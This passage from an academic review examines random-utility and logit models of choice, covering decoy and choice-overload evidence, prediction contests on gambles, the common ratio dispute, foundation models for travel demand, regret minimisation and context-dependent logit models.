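The most direct evidence against random utility on menus without an intended decoy comes from a larger experiment in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018), in which 2,135 people recruited online made 12,297 choices between lotteries. They had to solve a small puzzle to understand what a lottery offered, and the puzzles came in three levels of difficulty. Each menu included a default option that was worse than the lotteries but took no effort to understand.

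Aguiar and colleagues rejected random utility for the pooled choices. When they analysed each difficulty level separately, they rejected it only at the middle level, where they also found an attraction effect. Random utility passed at the easy and hard levels, but the preferences it implied at those two levels differed significantly. They should have been the same, because the same people were choosing among the same lotteries under the same payment rules. A random-utility model can thus fit the choices at a given level while misrepresenting what people want. A forecaster who estimated preferences when options were hard to understand would make poor predictions for a clearer menu.

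The logit attention model did better. It gives every group of options a weight, and the probability that a person considers a given group is its weight divided by the total weight of all the groups available. The person then picks the option they like best in that group. Aguiar and colleagues also allowed preferences to differ between people. They could not reject this model at any of the three levels of difficulty, nor could they reject that preferences were the same at all three.

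Logit attention can produce an attraction effect without any change in preferences. Suppose everyone prefers a competitor to a target, and the target to a decoy. When only the competitor and the target are on offer, the groups "target alone" and "competitor alone" each have a weight of 1, and "both" has a weight of 2. People choose the target only when they look at nothing else, which is 25% of the time. Now suppose adding the decoy only creates a new group, "target and decoy", with a weight of 2. The total weight is now 6, and people choose the target in groups with a combined weight of 3, so the extra attention to the target raises its share to 50%.

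In Manzini and Mariotti's simpler attention model, people notice each option with a fixed probability, whatever else is on the menu. The model fitted only at the level where understanding was hardest. Its choices always satisfy random utility, so it couldn't have produced the attraction effect at the middle level. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that incomplete attention led 24% of people to choose a worse option than they could have had at the hardest level, 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest. These estimates rely on a one-parameter formula for people's attitudes to risk, which the data didn't contradict.

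### Too many options

Choice overload is a rise in the share of people who choose nothing, or stick with a default, when the menu gets longer. In the study that made it famous, published by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in 2000, 30% of the shoppers who stopped at a table with 6 jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a table with 24. Under random utility, "buy nothing" is an option like any other, and adding jams can't make people more likely to choose it.

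Later results conflict. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 63 experimental conditions with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, though studies varied widely. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 people. They found that overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, or people were unsure what they wanted or wanted to choose with little effort. After accounting for these factors, they found a significant overall effect. But their measures of overload included regret and satisfaction as well as whether people chose, and lower satisfaction with a longer menu does not violate random utility. Aguiar and colleagues found no significant sign of overload, and neither random utility nor logit attention can produce overload.

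Dean and colleagues (2022) argued that the usual comparison of a short menu with a long one is too weak to detect choice overload. A longer menu is more likely to contain something a shopper likes, which lowers the share who buy nothing and can hide an increase caused by overload. They proposed testing whether the shares of people who choose the default, such as buying nothing, across many menus fit any random-utility model.

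Choices can violate random utility even when the default's share never rises as options are added. Suppose a shop sells one, two or three of the jams A, B and C. When it offers one, 50% of shoppers buy nothing, whichever jam it is. With any two on offer, 20% buy nothing, and with all three, 15% do. These shares fall as jams are added, so a simple comparison shows no overload. Under random utility, 15% of shoppers want none of the jams. Since 20% want neither A nor B, 5% must want only C, and likewise 5% want only A and 5% only B. Since 50% don't want A, 25% must want both B and C but not A, and the same holds for the other two pairs. These groups add up to 15 + 15 + 75 = 105% of shoppers, which is impossible. Given the shares for one and two jams, random utility allows at most 10% to buy nothing when all three are available, so the extra refusals must come from something other than taste.

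Dean and colleagues applied their test to an experiment with 12 options and a default, and found strong evidence of choice overload. They had also run a pilot with 24 options and a default, but it was too large to analyse conveniently because the number of possible rankings grows very quickly as options are added. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) introduced a method that cut the computation from 57 hours to 25 minutes. The pilot had 301 menus: every pair and trio that included the default, plus the full list. When Chang and colleagues used only the default's shares, the p-value was 0.108, which is the probability of a departure from random utility at least this large if random utility were true. With the shares of all the options, it was 0.139. Neither is evidence of a violation at the usual 5% level.

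The pilot therefore doesn't confirm the published result, and it is only weak evidence against it. When Chang and colleagues repeated the test on random selections of 12 of the pilot's 24 options, the median p-value was 0.42, so the test was generally weaker with fewer options. They also rejected random utility for choices generated by each of two AI language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

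### Ordinary menus and menus built to break the rule

Random utility does well in these general tests but clearly fails with beer and olive oil, partly because the menus differ. In Tversky's set, a lottery with a better chance of winning always has a smaller prize, so none is plainly worse than another and none can act as a decoy. McCausland and colleagues also showed the chances as shaded parts of a circle, the format in which Frederick and colleagues found that decoys had no effect. Such an experiment was very unlikely to find an attraction effect, even with participants who would show one elsewhere.

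The survey of 1,042 Canadians included some topics designed to produce attraction, similarity and compromise effects, but it had only about 40 answers for each menu. When an option gets around half the choices, the difference between its shares in two such menus has a standard error of 11 points, which is more than the average gain of 9 points in the original decoy experiment. Detecting a 9-point gain reliably would take about 480 people per menu. The survey's result in favour of random utility comes from combining many small pieces of evidence, so a few of the 32 topics could still have real decoy effects.

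The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Random utility describes most people's choices well when each option has some advantage, but it fails on certain menus that include a plainly inferior option. Such menus also occur outside laboratories, since many artists on the Japanese subscription site already had a decoy plan. The results at the middle level of difficulty in Aguiar and colleagues' experiment suggest that effort can also cause failures.

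Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, draws a similar contrast for the logit. He proves that, under mild technical conditions, the logit formula follows from four properties of choice:

- the constant ratio rule
- translation invariance: adding the same amount to every utility changes nothing
- presentation independence: the labels and order of the options don't matter
- context independence: two options with given utilities have the same odds in every setting

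He concludes from a review of the evidence that choices in typical economic experiments usually violate presentation independence and context independence, but mostly satisfy the constant ratio rule and translation invariance. He notes that evidence against the constant ratio rule tends to come from experiments designed to study similarity.

That last point is weaker than it sounds because, as Breitmoser himself observes, economists generally keep redundant options out of their experiments, so they seldom test the rule where it is likely to fail. Snacks, hospitals and ways to get to work naturally have close substitutes. Choices among Si's 17 snacks violated the rule without any special design, because the 31 people had different tastes. The rule may well describe one person choosing among a few distinct lotteries but still give misleading predictions for a market.

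His evidence on the other two failures is more useful, because both occur on ordinary menus. The order of options, round numbers and the first digit of a price all affect choice shares. As for context, people seem to adjust to the size of the stakes. Suppose two gambles differ by 0.3 in utility, and a logit gives the better one 57% of choices. If the experimenter multiplies every prize by ten and utility grows in proportion, the gap becomes 3 and the predicted share rises to 95%. But reviews of experiments in which people divide money with a stranger find that behaviour hardly depends on the amount. One well-known study of gambling did find that people became more cautious at higher stakes, but Breitmoser thinks this may be a product of the model fitted to the data.

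Contextual logit, a model by Nathaniel Wilcox, deals with the problem by dividing each utility by the range of utilities in the setting, so the better gamble gets the same share at both stakes. If the range is that of the whole experiment, this is still a random-utility model within the experiment. If it is the range of the options on offer, adding one very good or very bad option changes how noisy the choice between the others is, and the model is no longer a random-utility model. Either way, the noise in one setting is a poor guide to the noise in another, so a forecaster who moves a logit from small purchases to large ones should re-estimate its scale.

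## Comparisons with flexible models on real and simulated choosers

Prediction contests, unlike the Block–Marschak inequalities, test the linear formula itself. Researchers fit a simple model and a flexible one, such as a neural network, to the same choices and compare their errors on questions not used for fitting. Most of the large contests use gambles, because a few numbers describe a gamble completely and every model gets the same information.

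### Expected value as a linear rule

The simplest rule for choosing between gambles is to take the one with the higher expected value, the sum of each prize times its chance. An 80% chance of $4,000 has an expected value of $3,200. This rule is a linear utility whose attributes are the chances of each prize and whose weights are the prizes themselves. Adding Gumbel noise makes it a logit with one unknown, the size of the noise. Expected utility theory instead gives each prize x a weight u(x), which usually grows more slowly than x, so a cautious person can prefer a sure $3,000 to the gamble. The formula is still linear in the chances.

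People depart from that formula in at least two well-known ways. One is the certainty effect. In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of participants preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility favours the 3,000 in both choices if u(3,000) is more than 0.8 × u(4,000), because dividing both chances by four doesn't change the comparison. Expected value favours the 4,000 both times. People also give small chances too much weight, so many would rather have one chance in a thousand of $5,000 than a sure $5.

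Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in the same paper, replaces each chance with a subjective weight that is too high for small chances and too low for large ones, and it counts losses more heavily than gains. It still scores each gamble separately, so adding Gumbel noise to the scores also gives a logit, but with a nonlinear formula for the score.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

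Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier set. They trained neural networks restricted to match theories of decision-making. The expected-utility network, for example, could fit any curve for the utility function u, but the rest of its formula was the ordinary logit. For problems not used in training, the table gives the share in which each model correctly predicted the more popular gamble.

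| Model | What the computer was free to learn | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of each prize | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | The value of each prize and the weight of each chance | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two value curves and two chance curves, blended differently for each pair | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything | 84.8% |

A model with no restrictions did 3.4 points better than a formula linear in the probabilities. When the networks had only a few hundred problems to learn from, they did worse than theories with hand-made curves. Peterson and colleagues tried 21 other published theories, and none did better than prospect theory.

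Squared error fell most when a gamble's score could depend on the gamble it was paired with. Peterson and colleagues conclude that people value a gamble in the context of its alternative. But this result doesn't rule out random utility, because differences in taste between people could also explain it. They fitted the models to the pooled choices of many people, and every model that scored gambles separately used a single logit for the whole group. As in the KitKat and Fruit Snacks example, people with fixed but different tastes can produce pooled shares that no single logit fits.

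Prospect theory did among its worst on pairs in which every outcome of one gamble beat every outcome of the other, which fits this reading. A logit with enough noise that 80% of people take a sure $15 over a sure $10 predicts that only 57% will take a sure $11 over a sure $10, whereas practically everybody would. A random-utility model in which people differ in how much they value money, with no separate noise for each gamble, gets this right. Some of the gain from "context" is therefore evidence against the logit form, but a contest with only two gambles per question can't show how much, because it can't test regularity.

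### Contests with a few hundred gambles

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a public competition in which teams trained their models on 210 pairs of gambles and predicted the choices for 60 new ones. Twenty teams submitted models on time, and the only model that used no psychological theory came 16th. The winner used the predictions of BEAST, a model by Ido Erev and colleagues, and features based on BEAST's parts as inputs to a machine-learning method.

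BEAST begins with the linear rule. A simulated person takes the difference in expected value between the gambles, adds the difference between the averages of a few imagined outcomes, and then adds noise. The person may distort some of these outcomes by treating all prizes as equally likely (which exaggerates small chances), imagining the worst prize (which favours sure things), or noticing only whether she wins or loses. According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, a prediction averages the choices of 4,000 such people.

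Plonsky and colleagues compared BEAST with older theories on 48 of the new pairs, using the choices people made before they saw any results. The typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points of a gamble's share of choices.

| Theory | Typical error |
|---|---|
| BEAST | 10 points |
| Prospect theory with noise | 14 points |
| Decision by sampling (values come from comparisons with remembered amounts) | 21 points |
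| Prospect theory without noise | 37 points |
| Priority heuristic (compares one feature at a time, in a fixed order) | 49 points |

The two rows for prospect theory show how much noise matters. A rule without noise predicts a share of 0% or 100% for every gamble, so it is far off whenever people are divided. The priority heuristic's 49-point error is therefore weak evidence that nobody compares gambles that way.

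*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, adds two large data sets. On these, the winning hybrid predicted better than dozens of psychological models and neural networks trained on extensive data. It also generalised well to experiments with unfamiliar set-ups.

Prospect theory performed best in an earlier comparison of 58 models by He, Analytis and Bhatia. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) attributes the disagreement partly to that comparison's exclusion of models that need simulation, including BEAST. When Agassi and Plonsky added BEAST, prospect theory still performed best on gambles designed by researchers. On randomly selected gambles, BEAST did at least as well as prospect theory at predicting the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit the models.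 Researchers often design gambles to bring out the tendencies that prospect theory describes, so the random gambles are probably the fairer test.

Agassi and Plonsky present BEAST as a model in which a gamble's appeal depends on the alternative, through anticipated regret, but most of the model is compatible with random utility. The simulated person imagines the same good or bad luck for both gambles, and the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Each gamble therefore has its own random utility, correlated with the other's. The exceptions are the rule for imagining the worst prize, which compares the two gambles, and the noise, which disappears when one gamble is plainly better.

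In *Logit neural-network utility*, Hsieh, Ke and colleagues (2025) kept the logit and changed only the utility formula. Their network adds the expected utility of a gamble to extra terms that switch on past a threshold, for instance when one prize is almost certain or when the expected loss is large. They trained it on 169 of the competition's problems and tested it on 45. The network's typical error was 13.2 points, averaged over 15 training runs, compared with 14.1 for both a smooth one-parameter version of expected utility and a standard version of prospect theory. Expected value did clearly worse. Networks with more layers did no better than the two theories. Flexibility alone did not help either, since estimating a separate value for every prize raised expected utility's error to 44 points.

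The network's advantage came mainly from gambles that mix gains and losses, where its error was 10.8 points against 15.0 for expected utility. Hsieh and colleagues chose the best of the network's 15 runs by its performance on the test problems, so the 10.8 understates the network's error. Using a curved formula inside a logit reduced the error by about one point overall. BEAST, whose random terms are correlated, beat prospect theory by four points on a slightly different set of questions.

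### The common ratio dispute

Kahneman and Tversky's two questions are the standard example of the common ratio effect, a switch towards the riskier gamble when all the chances shrink in proportion. In 2024 McGranaghan, Nielsen and three co-authors argued that noise can produce the same pattern. Dividing all the chances by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, while a logit's noise stays the same size. If 80% of people take the sure 3,000, the logit implies a gap of 1.39. Dividing the chances by four reduces the gap to 0.35, so the logit predicts that 59% will take the 25% chance of 3,000, even though everybody follows expected utility plus noise.

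Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the argument depends on where the noise is. In a random expected utility model, people's value curves vary but there is no separate noise for each gamble. Everyone who prefers the sure 3,000 therefore also prefers the 25% chance of 3,000, and the share stays at 80%. Any fall below 80% refutes this model, while the model with separate noise for each gamble predicts a fall to 59%, even though both are random-utility models that are linear in the probabilities.

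Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose counting the effect only when the majority switches sides, which does not happen under either model. A survey of 143 experiments had found the effect in 78% of them by the usual comparison of shares. By the stricter test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the effect in 41% of those experiments and the reverse effect in 7%. In McGranaghan's own experiments, each effect appears in 10% by the same test.

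The stricter test can also give a false alarm, because a population can have both varied tastes and logit noise. Suppose 55% of people prefer the safe option by 4 units of utility and 45% prefer the other option by 8. The safe option then gets 54% in the first question and 46% in the second. But this only explains small reversals. If 80% choose the safe option in the first question, no mixture of logit choosers with expected utilities can bring its share in the second below 56%, and Kahneman and Tversky found 35%.

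McGranaghan's most lenient standard allows much more. It lets people err at any rate up to one half, and at different rates in the two questions. Suppose 60% of people truly prefer the safe option, and they never err in the first question but err 42% of the time in the second. If the other 40% err half the time in the first question and never in the second, the safe option's shares are 80% and 35%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on people who follow prospect theory. The lenient standard detected a departure from expected utility in 3 of them, and the majority test in 9,727.

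The two sides also differ over which gambles to use. McGranaghan and co-authors asked people to state the amounts of money that made two options equally good, over a wide range of prizes and probabilities, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise can shift these amounts in either direction even for people who follow expected utility. They also show that prospect theory predicts a reversal for only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Earlier researchers mostly compared options with similar expected values. A formula linear in the probabilities is therefore wrong for such options, by more than logit noise can explain, but it may be a decent approximation elsewhere.

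Apart from how people weigh probabilities, their choices between gambles are also inconsistent. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had each participant divide money 50 times among three assets, one of which would pay out. For 85% of participants, departures from consistent ranking, or from preferring plainly better prospects, were larger than the departures specific to expected utility. Random-utility models predict some inconsistency between questions, but a theory that only distorts probabilities, as prospect theory does, can't account for it.

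### Accurate predictions with the wrong response to price

Transport planners usually need to know what happens when a fare or timetable changes, and gambles have neither. In *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested two tabular foundation models, Mitra and TabPFN, on the Swissmetro survey and a sample of 10,000 recorded trips in London. These models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables of data so that they can make predictions from a new table with little adjustment.

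| Model | Correct, Swissmetro | Correct, London |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 63.7% | 69.8% |
| Mitra alone | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| TabPFN alone | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logit with Mitra's predictions added | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Logit with TabPFN's predictions added | 76.6% | 72.1% |

On their own, the networks predict the effects of fare changes poorly. When Wang and colleagues slightly raised the cost of one way to travel, Mitra's predicted share for it fell for only 51% of the London trips. On the Swissmetro data, Mitra's predictions implied that travellers would pay 0.30 francs to save an hour, compared with about 80 francs in the logit. Wang and colleagues suggest this is likely because richer people take more expensive trips, so the network associates a high price with being chosen.

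Their remedy, which they call an adapter, keeps the logit and adds the network's opinion as a correction:

V = V_logit + α · log(q) + g(q)

Here q is the probability that the network assigns to the option, α is a weight, and g is a small extra network that adjusts the result. The researchers first estimate an ordinary logit, forcing the weights on time and cost to be negative, then freeze those weights and estimate only the correction. When they change a fare in the finished model, they keep q fixed, so a higher price always lowers demand and the value of time is the same as in the logit.

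The 13-point gain on Swissmetro is large but may not carry over to new travellers. Each respondent answered nine questions, and the test set has 1,608 answers, which is not a multiple of nine. The split therefore seems to be by answer rather than by person, so a flexible model could have used answers in the training set to identify respondents in the test set. On the London data the gain was about 2 points.

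Higher accuracy also does not make the predicted response to price more reliable. The logit's weights are measured relative to its noise. A correction that explains more of the choices leaves less noise, so the weights on time and cost should grow, but the adapter holds them fixed. With the cost weight of −0.4 from the trip example, a commuter with a 50% chance of driving becomes 10 points less likely to drive per extra dollar. If the correction raises that chance to 90%, an extra dollar lowers it by only about 4 points. The predicted response has the right direction by construction, but it may well be too small. Like the hospital study's random forests, the foundation models predict current choices better than they predict the effect of a change.

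### Choosers whose rule is known

Nobody knows the true rule behind real people's choices, so researchers can simulate a chooser with a known rule and test how well a linear model describes its choices.

A tenant might compare flats by three features in strict order. She takes the flat with a lift. If both or neither have one, she takes the flat with parking, and if that is also a tie, the one with a balcony. She never trades one feature against another. Yet weights of 4 for the lift, 2 for parking and 1 for the balcony reproduce all her choices, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. The eight possible flats score 0 to 7, in her order of preference, so a tenant who really did add up these points would make the same choices. If all three weights are ten times as large, a logit model gives the flat she chooses a probability above 99.9%.

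A linear model can predict choices well even with the wrong weights. Counting features, which gives them equal weights, agrees with her in 21 of the 28 possible pairs of flats, ties in six and is wrong in one. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this robustness famous in the 1970s, when he showed that linear formulas with equal weights often predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than experts did.

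But in 19 of those 28 pairs, one flat has everything the other has and more, so any sensible rule chooses correctly. In the other nine, counting is right twice, wrong once and tied six times, which is little better than chance. Eric Johnson, Robert Meyer and Sanjoy Ghose made a similar point about fitted models in *When Choice Models Fail* (1989). Using simulated choosers, they found that a model that trades attributes off against each other can poorly approximate simpler rules when the attributes are negatively correlated, so that an option good on one is usually bad on another.

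The trip example has that structure, since the faster trips cost more. A commuter who rejects any trip that takes longer than 45 minutes or costs more than $5 always chooses the train, which takes 40 minutes and costs $4. The train's linear utility is the average of the car's and the bus's, so a logit with weights only on minutes and dollars can never predict a share above one third for it. Adding a constant for the train would let the model fit this menu. But if the train slowed to 46 minutes, the commuter would stop taking it, while the model would predict only a slight drop in the train's share.

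A linear model with separate weights for a lift and parking cannot represent a tenant who needs both and finds a flat with only one as useless as a flat with neither. Each weight would have to be zero, so having both would also add nothing. Adding a yes-or-no attribute for "has both" solves the problem, if the researcher thinks to include it.

Accuracy, the usual measure of success, can miss a linear model's errors. Suppose a renter has no use for a flat unless it has both a lift and a second feature. She sees every pair of the four possible flats equally often and picks at random between useless ones. The best-fitting logit gives each feature a weight of about 1.3 and correctly predicts 75% of her choices. No model could do better, because half of her choices are coin tosses. But the logit also predicts that a flat with only a lift will beat a flat with neither feature 78% of the time, when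 the true figure is 50%. A landlord who relied on it might install a lift that doesn't make her more likely to choose the flat.

Some choice rules can't be reproduced by any model that gives each option a fixed score. Suppose a commuter ignores price differences of $3 or less and takes the faster trip, but otherwise takes the cheaper one. She picks the car over the train and the train over the bus because each is faster, but the bus over the car because it is more than $3 cheaper. This kind of priority rule with a threshold is called a lexicographic semiorder. If she always follows it, each of the three choices has a 100% share, and no random-utility model can match shares that add up to 300%.

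In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) simulated five kinds of chooser, which followed a linear utility, a curved one, a preference for a middle value of each attribute, a lexicographic semiorder, or a rule in which evidence for each option builds up with varying attention. They then fitted four methods to each chooser, using a few hundred choices at most. On the study's main measure of fit, the logit was not the best for any of the five. A method that fits a smooth curve to each attribute outperformed it even for the linear choosers, although the logit's formula matched theirs exactly. That method also penalises extreme estimates, which may have helped more than the curves did, since there were up to 15 weights to learn from 300 noisy choices.

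People who prefer middle values were the hardest to learn. With 10 to 100 choices to train on, the best method's average score was 2,056, where lower is better and tossing a coin would score about 2,100. So a flexible method that drops the logit's assumptions can still fail to find the rule when there is little data. Even with plenty of data, the rule may be hard for people to interpret. *Machine learning for modeling human decisions* draws on results in computational learning theory to argue that converting an accurate predictive model into an equally accurate interpretable one is sometimes computationally intractable.

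Cao and colleagues also tried the four methods on 822 real people, who had each chosen between energy policies 16 times. They trained a separate model for each person on ten answers and tested it on the other six. The logit and a neural network most often got five or six of the six right. The neural network was clearly better on the measure of fit, but the logit had no usable score for 642 people because it had given some answer a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Ten answers are often too few to estimate one person's weights on four attributes, let alone to tell whether that person adds the weighted attributes together.

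## Models built to repair the failures

Researchers who want a model to produce decoy and compromise effects usually keep the logit formula but let each option's score depend on everything else on offer:

P(i from S) = exp[Vᵢ(S)] / Σⱼ exp[Vⱼ(S)]

Here S is the choice set, Vᵢ(S) is the score of option i in that set, and the sum runs over the options in S. McFadden introduced this general form, the "mother logit", in the 1970s. With no restriction on the scores, it can fit any choice shares, so it can't forecast. For ten products with no recorded attributes, it also needs 4,097 constants, compared with nine for an ordinary logit. According to Hess and colleagues, McFadden suggested it as an alternative for testing the constant ratio rule. To forecast with it, researchers have to restrict how the other options can affect an option's score, and they have tried several restrictions.

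### Avoiding regret

Chorus (2010), in *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization*, assumes that people try to avoid regretting the options they turn down. His model compares an option with each rival, one attribute at a time, and adds up the shortfalls. The regret of option i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Σₘ ln(1 + exp[βₘ(xⱼₘ − xᵢₘ)])

where j runs over the rivals, m over the attributes, xᵢₘ is option i's value on attribute m, and βₘ is the weight on that attribute. The choice shares then follow the logit formula with Vᵢ = −Rᵢ. The model has exactly as many unknowns as a linear logit.

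The logarithm makes the comparison lopsided. An option that trails a rival by 3 units of weighted utility on one attribute gets a regret of 3.05 from that comparison, a level option gets 0.69, and one that leads by 3 units gets 0.05. Each further dollar behind on price therefore adds nearly the full price weight to regret, while getting further ahead on time reduces regret very little. This favours options in the middle, which never trail by much. The table applies the formula to the trip example, with the same weights of −0.05 per minute and −0.4 per dollar.

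| Option | Regret | Share, regret model | Share, linear logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (30 minutes, $6) | 3.74 | 18% | 24% |
| Train (40 minutes, $4) | 2.99 | 38% | 32% |
| Bus (50 minutes, $2) | 2.84 | 44% | 44% |

Some of this shift arises because regret adds up over two rivals, which has much the same effect as larger weights. Chorus gives an example that avoids this complication. Three options have equal linear utility, but one is strong on the first of two attributes, another is strong on the second, and the third is halfway between them on both. The linear logit gives each option a third of the choices, while the regret model gives the middle one 37%.

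The formula can also produce an attraction effect. Suppose a coach takes 90 minutes and costs $2.50, and an express train takes 30 minutes and costs $10. With the trip weights, their linear utilities are equal, so each gets half the choices. Then a second coach is added that is as slow as the first but costs $5. The express train is now more expensive than two alternatives, which adds 2.2 to its regret, while the first coach's regret rises by only 1.0. The first coach's share rises to 61%, which violates regularity. But the model also predicts that 21% of travellers will choose the second coach, which costs more than the first and is no faster. In the original decoy experiment, the decoys got 2% of choices.

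With two options, the regret model reduces exactly to the linear logit. The Danish drivers' questions all had two options, so the model can't explain why the drivers put four different values on an hour.

Chorus fitted both models to two thirds of each of four data sets and predicted the remaining choices. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the option the person chose.

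| What people were choosing | Choices predicted | Linear logit | Regret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car or train trip in a simulator | 136 | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| A travel-information service | 463 | 53.5% | 53.7% |
| A car park on a campus | 167 | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| A shopping centre | 503 | 22.4% | 22.7% |

For the information services, Chorus had to drop the fifth of answers in which people chose none of them. Regret depends only on how an option compares with its rivals, so three bad services cause no more regret than three good ones, and the model has no natural way to include "none of these". This rules out the regret model for many shopping questions.

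Chorus, van Cranenburgh and Dekker (2014), in *Random Regret Minimization for consumer choice modeling*, collected 43 published comparisons of regret and utility models. The regret model fitted significantly better in 15, the utility model in 15, and 13 were ties. Nearly all the gaps were small. Seven comparisons also tested the models on choices held back from fitting. The regret model gave those choices a higher probability in four comparisons and a lower one in one, again by small margins. Models that treat some attributes as regret and others as ordinary utility won about two thirds of the time. However, five attributes allow 32 such combinations, and a researcher who tries them all and keeps the best will usually find one that fits a little better.

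Chorus and colleagues expected regret to matter most when a choice is hard or when people must defend it. The results broadly agree. Regret models did better on cars, dating profiles and politicians' policy choices, while utility models did better on leisure trips and drivers' routes. Chorus and colleagues did not formally test this pattern.

The regret model and the linear logit differ more in their forecasts than in how well they fit the data. In a study of company-car drivers, the two fitted about equally well, yet their predicted market shares were more than 5 percentage points apart in 26% of cases, and they predicted different most popular options in 7% of the choice sets. For Dutch commuters, the regret model predicted a 27% share for a compromise route, and the linear logit predicted 23%. Chorus and colleagues suggest treating the two forecasts as scenarios and preferring a policy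 that does well under both. That is reasonable advice, but it implies that the data can't show which model is better. Only five of the 43 comparisons used records of real choices, and nearly all of them compared the regret model with the plain linear formula. Few researchers have checked whether it outperforms a logit with nonlinear attribute effects.

### Weights that shift with the menu

Most people are more willing to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $10 purchase than on a $120 one. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) uses this result from Tversky and Kahneman as motivation. In a linear model with fixed weights, both trips are the same trade of 20 minutes for $5, because only differences in price matter.

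The linear context logit lets the weights move. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, write the score as

Vᵢ(S) = (θ + A·x̄) · xᵢ

where xᵢ lists option i's attributes, x̄ is the average of those attributes over the whole set, θ holds the basic weights, and A is a table of numbers showing how the average of one attribute shifts the weight on another. Two attributes need two basic weights and four shifts. The log-likelihood still has no local maximum below the highest one, so estimation is about as dependable as for an ordinary logit.

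Suppose the weight on price is −0.48 plus 0.02 for every dollar of the average price of the available options. The car, train and bus cost $4 on average, so the weight is −0.4, as before. Now add a taxi that takes 30 minutes and costs $20. The average price rises to $8 and the weight on price shrinks to −0.32. Only 0.3% of commuters take the taxi, but it makes the $6 drive look cheaper, so the car's share rises from 24% to 29% and the bus's falls from 44% to 38%. The rise in the car's share violates regularity, so the model can represent effects that no random-utility model can.

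Tomlinson and Benson tested the model on several data sets. The table gives the chosen option's average position in each model's ranking, from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last).

| Data | Linear logit | Linear context logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings on Expedia | 0.386 | 0.380 | 0.320 |
| Favourite of ten kinds of sushi | 0.273 | 0.274 | 0.272 |
| Hypothetical cars, six at a time | 0.294 | 0.266 | 0.293 |

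The clearest gain is for the cars, but it is probably spurious. People who saw more trucks were more likely to choose a truck, and the effect was large enough to make Tomlinson and Benson suspicious. They checked the original survey and found that its designers had built each set of cars to resemble the vehicle the household already planned to buy. The hotel data have a similar problem because Expedia decides which hotels to show each user. On those data, mixed logit improved the ranking about ten times as much as the context terms did, although the context logit had a very slightly better likelihood over the data as a whole.

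The sushi menus were random, so they give a fairer test. People who saw oilier menus showed a stronger dislike of oily sushi, and chance would produce an effect that large about once in 700,000 tries. But the context terms did not improve prediction. The effect also doesn't show that the menu changed anybody's taste, because a mix of fixed tastes can produce it. If half the people love oily fish and half hate it, and nine of the ten pieces are oily, the haters all choose the lean piece. It gets half the choices, so the group seems to dislike oil. If only one piece is oily, that piece gets half the choices and the group seems to love oil.

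### Options that push and pull each other

The pairwise context model of Seshadri and colleagues drops attributes altogether and gives each ordered pair of options a number:

Vᵢ(S) = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ

The sum runs over the other options in S, and uᵢⱼ is the amount by which the presence of j raises or lowers the score of i. (They call it a "context dependent random utility model", although it isn't a random-utility model in the usual sense.)

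In the ventilator experiment, adding the decoy D raised patient B's share among laypeople from 38% to 48%, and hardly anyone chose D. Only differences in score matter, so A's score can be set to zero. To fit these shares, A's presence must give B a score of −0.49, the logarithm of 38/62, and D's presence must add 0.41. The total is −0.08, which gives B 48%. The model can fit any shares with three options, so this fit is not evidence for it. It starts to make predictions with four options, where it assumes that D still adds 0.41 to B's lead over A whichever other options are available.

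Seshadri and colleagues prove that no amount of data can determine the u's if every choice set has the same number of options. Suppose three options offered together get 80%, 10% and 10% of choices. The constant ratio rule then fixes the shares when only two of them are offered, but the pairwise model allows any shares. A survey that offers two options in every question, like the Danish one, can't show how options raise or lower each other's appeal.

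The number of unknowns also grows quickly, from 89 for ten options to 14,279 for 120. To reduce it, Seshadri and colleagues give each option two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects others and one for how others affect it, and multiply the lists together to get the u's. They tested this on 3,355 answers to a task in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. A fixed score for each photograph works badly here, because a beach is the odd one out beside two mountains but not beside a mountain and another beach. The compressed models predicted new answers clearly better than the full model, which in turn did better than logit and mixed logit.

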